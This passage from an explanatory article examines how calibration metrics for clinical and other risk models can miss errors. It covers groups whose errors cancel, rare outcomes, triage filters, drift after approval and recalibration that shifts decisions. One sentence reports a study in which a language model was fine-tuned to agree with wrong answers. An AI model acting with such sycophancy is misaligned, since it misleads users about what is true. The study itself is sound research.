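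This version also works better with many bands. When the approver looks for evidence of error, each extra band adds another chance of a false alarm. If the approver instead requires evidence that the model is well calibrated in every band, extra bands can't make it easier for a bad model to pass, but they do make it harder for a good one, because each band needs enough patients.

The hospital would normally need a floor on the true frequency as well as a ceiling, to prevent overtreatment. The two tolerances don't have to be equal. For a disease where a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan, the hospital could accept a true frequency of 6% in the 10% band but not 13%.

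Hospitals can easily copy the banking practice of fixing the bands before the test. Keeping the outcomes from the developer is harder, because a hospital usually tests on past scans that already have diagnoses. It can withhold those diagnoses or use only patients who arrive after the developer has delivered the final model. In both cases someone other than the developer has to run the test. This is stricter than banking practice, where the staff who validate a bank's models work for the bank.

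## Errors that a single calibration figure misses

A model can have zero error on every calibration metric and still give every patient the wrong probability. Switching to another calibration metric won't reveal the problem if the test cases mix patients whose risks differ in ways the model ignores, or if they differ from the cases the model will be used on. An approver's choice of test cases may therefore matter more than their choice of metric.

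### Groups whose errors cancel

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of a disease for each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 of the men and 300 of the women have it. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 400 of the 2,000 patients have the disease, but it overestimates the men's risk by 10 percentage points and underestimates the women's by the same amount. A clinic that treats patients above a 15% risk would treat all the men, whose real risk is 10%, while one with a 25% cutoff would treat none of the women, whose real risk is 30%.

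Ryder, Badarny and colleagues (2026), in *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, found signs of opposite errors in two groups among 487 stroke patients at a hospital in northern Israel. Their model predicted deaths in hospital from age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation. It predicted too few deaths among Jewish patients (25.4, when 31 died) and too many among Arab patients (15.6, when 10 died). Predicted and actual deaths both total 41 because logistic regression makes the totals match on the data used to fit it, so the match is not evidence that the model is well calibrated. The evidence of opposite errors is weak. Chance could explain the gap in each group separately, and a direct test of the difference between the groups gives p = 0.048.

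Some models are well calibrated across groups. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction*, a study of people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, the predicted and observed numbers of events matched among Black, White, female and male patients. The average size of the error was slightly larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012).

*Multicalibration* is the requirement that a model be calibrated within every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, express it as a limit α on the net error in each group and each interval I of predictions. In its simplest form, this is

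$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\in I\}\,(Y-f(X))\big]\Big|\le\alpha,$$

where h(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. This is the cutoff error with the other patients left out of the sum. To reduce it, they train decision trees to correct the model's remaining errors, using both the original data and the model's own prediction as inputs. Each correction changes the predictions and can create new errors, so they repeat the process until it stops helping on held-out data. In live tests at Meta, this method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. It also lowered ordinary ECE for 86% of more than 120 models, so calibrating the groups usually improved the overall figure too.

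The choice of groups can affect how much a correction reduces calibration error. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) covers 160,016 visits to a Boston emergency department and reports ECE in groups defined by race and gender together, such as Asian women. Correcting the model for race and gender separately lowered the average ECE of these groups from 0.083 to 0.074, while correcting for the combined groups lowered it to 0.065. The model's AUC hardly changed.

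Correcting predictions for the whole population at once can improve a group's calibration in one respect and worsen it in another. In *Development and validation of a prediction model for cardiovascular–kidney–metabolic syndrome progression*, recalibration brought the average prediction for people without high blood pressure closer to the truth, but moved the calibration slope for that group from 0.93 to 0.78, further from the ideal of 1.

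Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that perfect calibration in every group doesn't make decisions equally reliable across groups. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose risk of disease is at least 50%, and the treated patients all have a 60% risk in one group and a 90% risk in another. Then 40% of those treated in the first group are healthy, compared with 10% in the second.

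### Rare outcomes

Most calibration metrics average over all cases, so errors on a few important ones may barely affect the result. Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk of disease for 100 of 10,000 patients, but only 20 of those 100 have the disease, and the model is exactly right about everyone else. Its ECE is only 0.003, although it overstates the risk for those 100 patients by 30 percentage points.

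There may also be too few high-risk cases to check whether their predictions are well calibrated. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.0012 for weekly dropout predictions. The three highest-risk bins held only 19 predictions in total, and the paper warns against targeting students based on high scores alone. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) found the same problem around a referral cutoff. On later data, its model had a calibration slope of 0.965 and an intercept of −0.008, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0, but the uncertainty about predictions near the cutoff remained too large to certify the referral decisions.

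Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. One of them, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Its expected calibration error averaged 2.1 percentage points over the 25 conditions, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition being predicted and 8.9 points among those who didn't.

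A perfectly calibrated model can have a large error among patients who have a condition, although such errors have been taken as evidence of severe miscalibration. Calibration compares predictions with outcomes among patients given the same predicted risk, whereas these errors are calculated separately for patients with and without the condition. If 6% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 6% risk, its ECE is zero, but its error is 94 points among patients with the condition and 6 points among the rest. For one rare respiratory condition, MedFuse's error was 0.7 overall, 92.1 among patients with the condition and 5.5 among those without it, which is almost what this constant prediction would give. The 92.1 therefore mainly reflects poor discrimination rather than miscalibration.

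Their finding about referrals to doctors is more worrying. A hospital might send uncertain cases to a doctor and rely on the model for the rest, where its predictions should be more reliable. For MedFuse, however, removing uncertain cases lowered the average AUC from 0.739 to 0.705 over a range of removal rules, and temperature scaling didn't improve the lower figure. A prediction of 6% counts as confident, so a patient whose rare disease the model misses is unlikely to reach the doctor.

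### Cases that reach the decision

A model's score can be well calibrated at output but badly calibrated by the time it is used. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Microsoft's advertising platform, where a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. Filters then remove some ads, and the rest enter an auction that uses the score. In two regions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 156 and 185 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at the model's output, and 784 and 809 just before the auction. Under an approval limit of 500 basis points, the same model would pass at the first point and fail at the second.

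To see how this happens, let A be 1 for a case that gets through the filter. Among cases with the same prediction f,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y-f\mid A=1,f]=\mathbb{E}[Y-f\mid f]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y-f,\,A\mid f)}{\Pr(A=1\mid f)}.$$

For a calibrated model, the first term on the right is zero. The second is zero if the filter uses only the score, because cases with the same score then have the same chance of getting through, whatever their outcome. It is usually nonzero if the filter uses information about the outcome that the score lacks. On the advertising platform, the filters had kept the less relevant ads among those with the same score. The second term accounted for −7.5 percentage points of a total gap of −7.3, and for −7.0 points of another gap of −7.8.

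Somani and colleagues reproduced the effect with public advertising data. When the simulated filter used information that the score did not, ECE among the cases that passed the filter was 685 basis points, compared with 61 for a random selection of the same size. When both used the same information, the figures were 92 and 59.

The same could happen in hospital triage, because nurses see things that aren't in the model's data. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 30% and 300 of them have the disease. A nurse sends the 100 who look most ill straight to a specialist, and 90 of them have the disease. Of the 900 who remain, 210 have it, or 23%, so the model overstates their risk by about 7 points. If the nurse instead sends home 400 patients who look well, 20 of whom have the disease, then 280 of the remaining 600 have it, or 47%, and the model understates their risk by about 17 points.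 A calibration test on all 1,000 patients would detect neither error, because 30% of the whole group has the disease, as predicted.

The remedy is to calibrate and test on the cases that reach the decision. Somani and colleagues fitted a correction to about 500,000 ads that had passed the filters. This lowered ECE before the auction to 314 and 234 basis points. The correction has to be refitted when the filters change.

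### Conditions that change after approval

Approval tests use past data, and calibration can worsen afterwards even if the model and the filters stay the same. Better treatment is one cause of this. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* tested a tool that predicts the five-year risk of a poor outcome in IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. Patients on newer drugs did better than the tool predicted, and its average error was above 10 percentage points.

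Lenders face similar changes. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three kinds of credit model on data from a later period. ECE was between 0.071 and 0.081, although AUC was slightly higher than on the original data. Recalibration lowered ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. The models could still rank borrowers, but most of their probabilities were too high or too low.

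The most extreme figures come from a stress test in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026). Recalibration brought ECE to 0.000 on the original kidney patients, but on patients from another database, ECE was above 0.68 for all five models and the AUC was no better than guessing. An ECE of zero on one population therefore doesn't guarantee a low ECE on another. The second population was meant to be unlike the first, so these figures don't estimate the error in a real deployment.

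Testing calibration on the original population can even lead to choosing the model that will be worse calibrated later. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, including reading mammograms and chest X-rays, and tested them on images from other scanners, places and populations. Methods that improved calibration on the new images often worsened it on the original ones.

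Detecting these changes requires outcomes, which can take years to arrive for a five-year risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes one system that updates a calibration curve as outcomes come in and raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. It also describes a method that estimates calibration from the characteristics of new patients, without outcomes. This method could detect that patients had become older, but not that a new drug had halved the risk of otherwise identical patients.

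Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, as do separate tests of many bins. With monthly tests at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. It detected changes well in simulations where they affected all cases, but much more slowly when they affected only some.

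Small changes in calibration may go undetected. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained a language model to agree with wrong answers. On 1,000 questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model (p = 0.38). Either the training hardly affected calibration or 1,000 questions were too few to detect the effect.

An alarm doesn't reveal the cause either. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who correct a model without asking why it went wrong. Its main example is the Framingham score for heart disease, which overstated the risk for Japanese American men and understated it for Indigenous Australians. The cause matters because a model can look miscalibrated when its predictions lead to effective treatment. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 30%, and the treatment halves that risk,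 so only 15% fall ill. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 15%, doctors may stop giving the treatment that lowered the risk.

### Overstated and understated risk

ECE, smCE, dCE, the cutoff error and calibration decision loss treat overstated and understated risk alike. At a fixed cutoff, the direction can determine whether an error does any harm. Here is a clinic that treats at 10%, with a model that is off by six points:

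| True risk | Predicted risk | Decision | Harm per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% | Treat | None |
| 14% | 8% | Don't treat | 140 diseased patients go untreated |
| 6% | 12% | Treat | 940 healthy patients are treated |
| 6% | 0% | Don't treat | None |

Exact ECE is 0.06 in every row. The table counts only harm that the right prediction would have avoided. If the 10% cutoff reflects the clinic's priorities, the second and third rows are equally bad, because one missed case counts as much as nine needless treatments. But the errors harm different people. With bowel polyps, for example, overstated risk leads to needless colonoscopies and understated risk leads to missed diagnoses, as *Risk factors associated with colorectal adenomas and the formulation of prediction models* notes.

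An approver can't assume that a developer's errors are all in the same direction. *Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk* tested several models on the same group of Australian patients with chronic lung disease. The models for hospital admission overstated risk, while those for death understated it.

The signed average of Y − f(X) shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. Opposite errors cancel in this average, so it needs to be paired with a symmetric metric. In the advertising study, the signed gaps of −7.3 and −7.8 points were almost as large in magnitude as the ECEs of 7.8 and 8.1 points, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction.

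### Better calibration without better decisions

Correcting a model's probabilities can unintentionally change the decisions based on them. Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York use a model to identify patients whom a dietician should check for malnutrition. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) found that the model overstated risk, with an average error of 0.24 for women and 0.15 for men. Recalibration lowered the overall average error from 0.19 to 0.01, but the share of malnourished patients the model flagged fell from 75% to 35%. That would mean about 1,600 fewer patients flagged among the 4,005 who were malnourished in the study's test period.

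But the share of other patients whom the model correctly left alone rose from 74% to 93%. This probably happened because recalibration lowered most predictions while the cutoff stayed the same. Lowering the cutoff would bring back the old referrals, because this kind of recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore needs to reconsider its cutoff at the same time.

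Recalibration may also have no effect on decisions that depend only on rank. For example, a hospital that treats the 100 patients with the highest scores gains nothing from a correction that preserves their order. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, studied models that rank candidate materials so that a laboratory can run compute-intensive simulations on the most promising ones. "Calibration" in this study means correcting predicted energies, not probabilities, but the same reasoning applies. Shifting all the energies within a chemical system by the same amount improved a standard accuracy measure by about 1.5 percentage points but saved no additional simulations, because the order within each system stayed the same. A more flexible correction improved accuracy by 3.2 and 3.5 points for two models, but reduced the share of simulations saved by 3.3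 and 2.2 points. The evidence is retrospective and covers only 15 chemical systems.

Better calibration did help in the advertising study, where the auction used the scores as probabilities. After the correction, people saw 3% fewer ads in one region and 9% fewer in the other, and clicked on a larger share of them, with no significant change in revenue.

### What it costs to look closer

Approvers can compute ECE, smCE or the cutoff error for just part of the test set, such as women, patients who remain after triage, or predictions between 8% and 12%, though each extra figure needs data. The choice of metric still matters, because bins, jumps and gaming affect a figure for one group as much as a figure for everyone.

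The table shows how many cases it takes to measure the cutoff error to within 0.02, using the same large-sample approximation as before (σ = 0.4):

| What the approver checks | Cases |
|---|---|
| The whole population | 2,500 |
| Ten equal groups, with 95% confidence in each result | 25,000 |
| Ten equal groups, with 95% confidence in all ten results together | 42,000 |
| The same, with a random sample in which the smallest group is 5% of patients | 83,000 |
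| Two sexes, four age bands and four regions, with 95% confidence in all ten results together | 17,000 |

The last row assumes that the sexes, age bands and regions are each equal in size. It requires fewer cases because every patient belongs to three groups. An approver who can choose whom to test can also avoid needing 83,000 cases by testing about 4,200 patients from each group.

Studies vary widely in how much data they have for each group. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a study by Barda and colleagues that recalibrated two risk scores for combinations of age, sex, ethnicity and other traits. The study had more than a million patients and required at least 5,000 in each group. One subgroup in the cardiovascular–kidney–metabolic study had 89 people and three events, which is too few for any metric.

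Looking for the worst group also raises the null reading. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 10,000 patients in ten equal groups, its cutoff error is typically about 0.006 overall but 0.03 in the worst group. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving less weight to groups with noisier results. That makes sense when the goal is to find evidence of miscalibration, but it can hide a serious error in a small group. If a model overstates risk by 20 points for 1% of patients, the paper's weighted error for that group is about 0.02. The multicalibration formula above, which does not adjust for group size, gives only 0.002. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the highest ECE within any group, which would be 0.20 here. An approver who wants evidence of safety needs this within-group figure.

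Checking predictions near a cutoff requires a large sample when few patients have predictions there. At a cutoff of 10%, measuring the average error to within two percentage points takes about 860 patients with predictions close to 10%. If 5% of all patients have such predictions, the approver needs about 17,000 patients in total. Similarly, if one patient in ten remains after triage, testing 2,500 remaining patients requires 25,000 arrivals, though only the 2,500 need a confirmed diagnosis. A sample collected before approval can't cover patients who arrive after conditions change, so the hospital has to collect new outcomes for every group it wants to keep checking.
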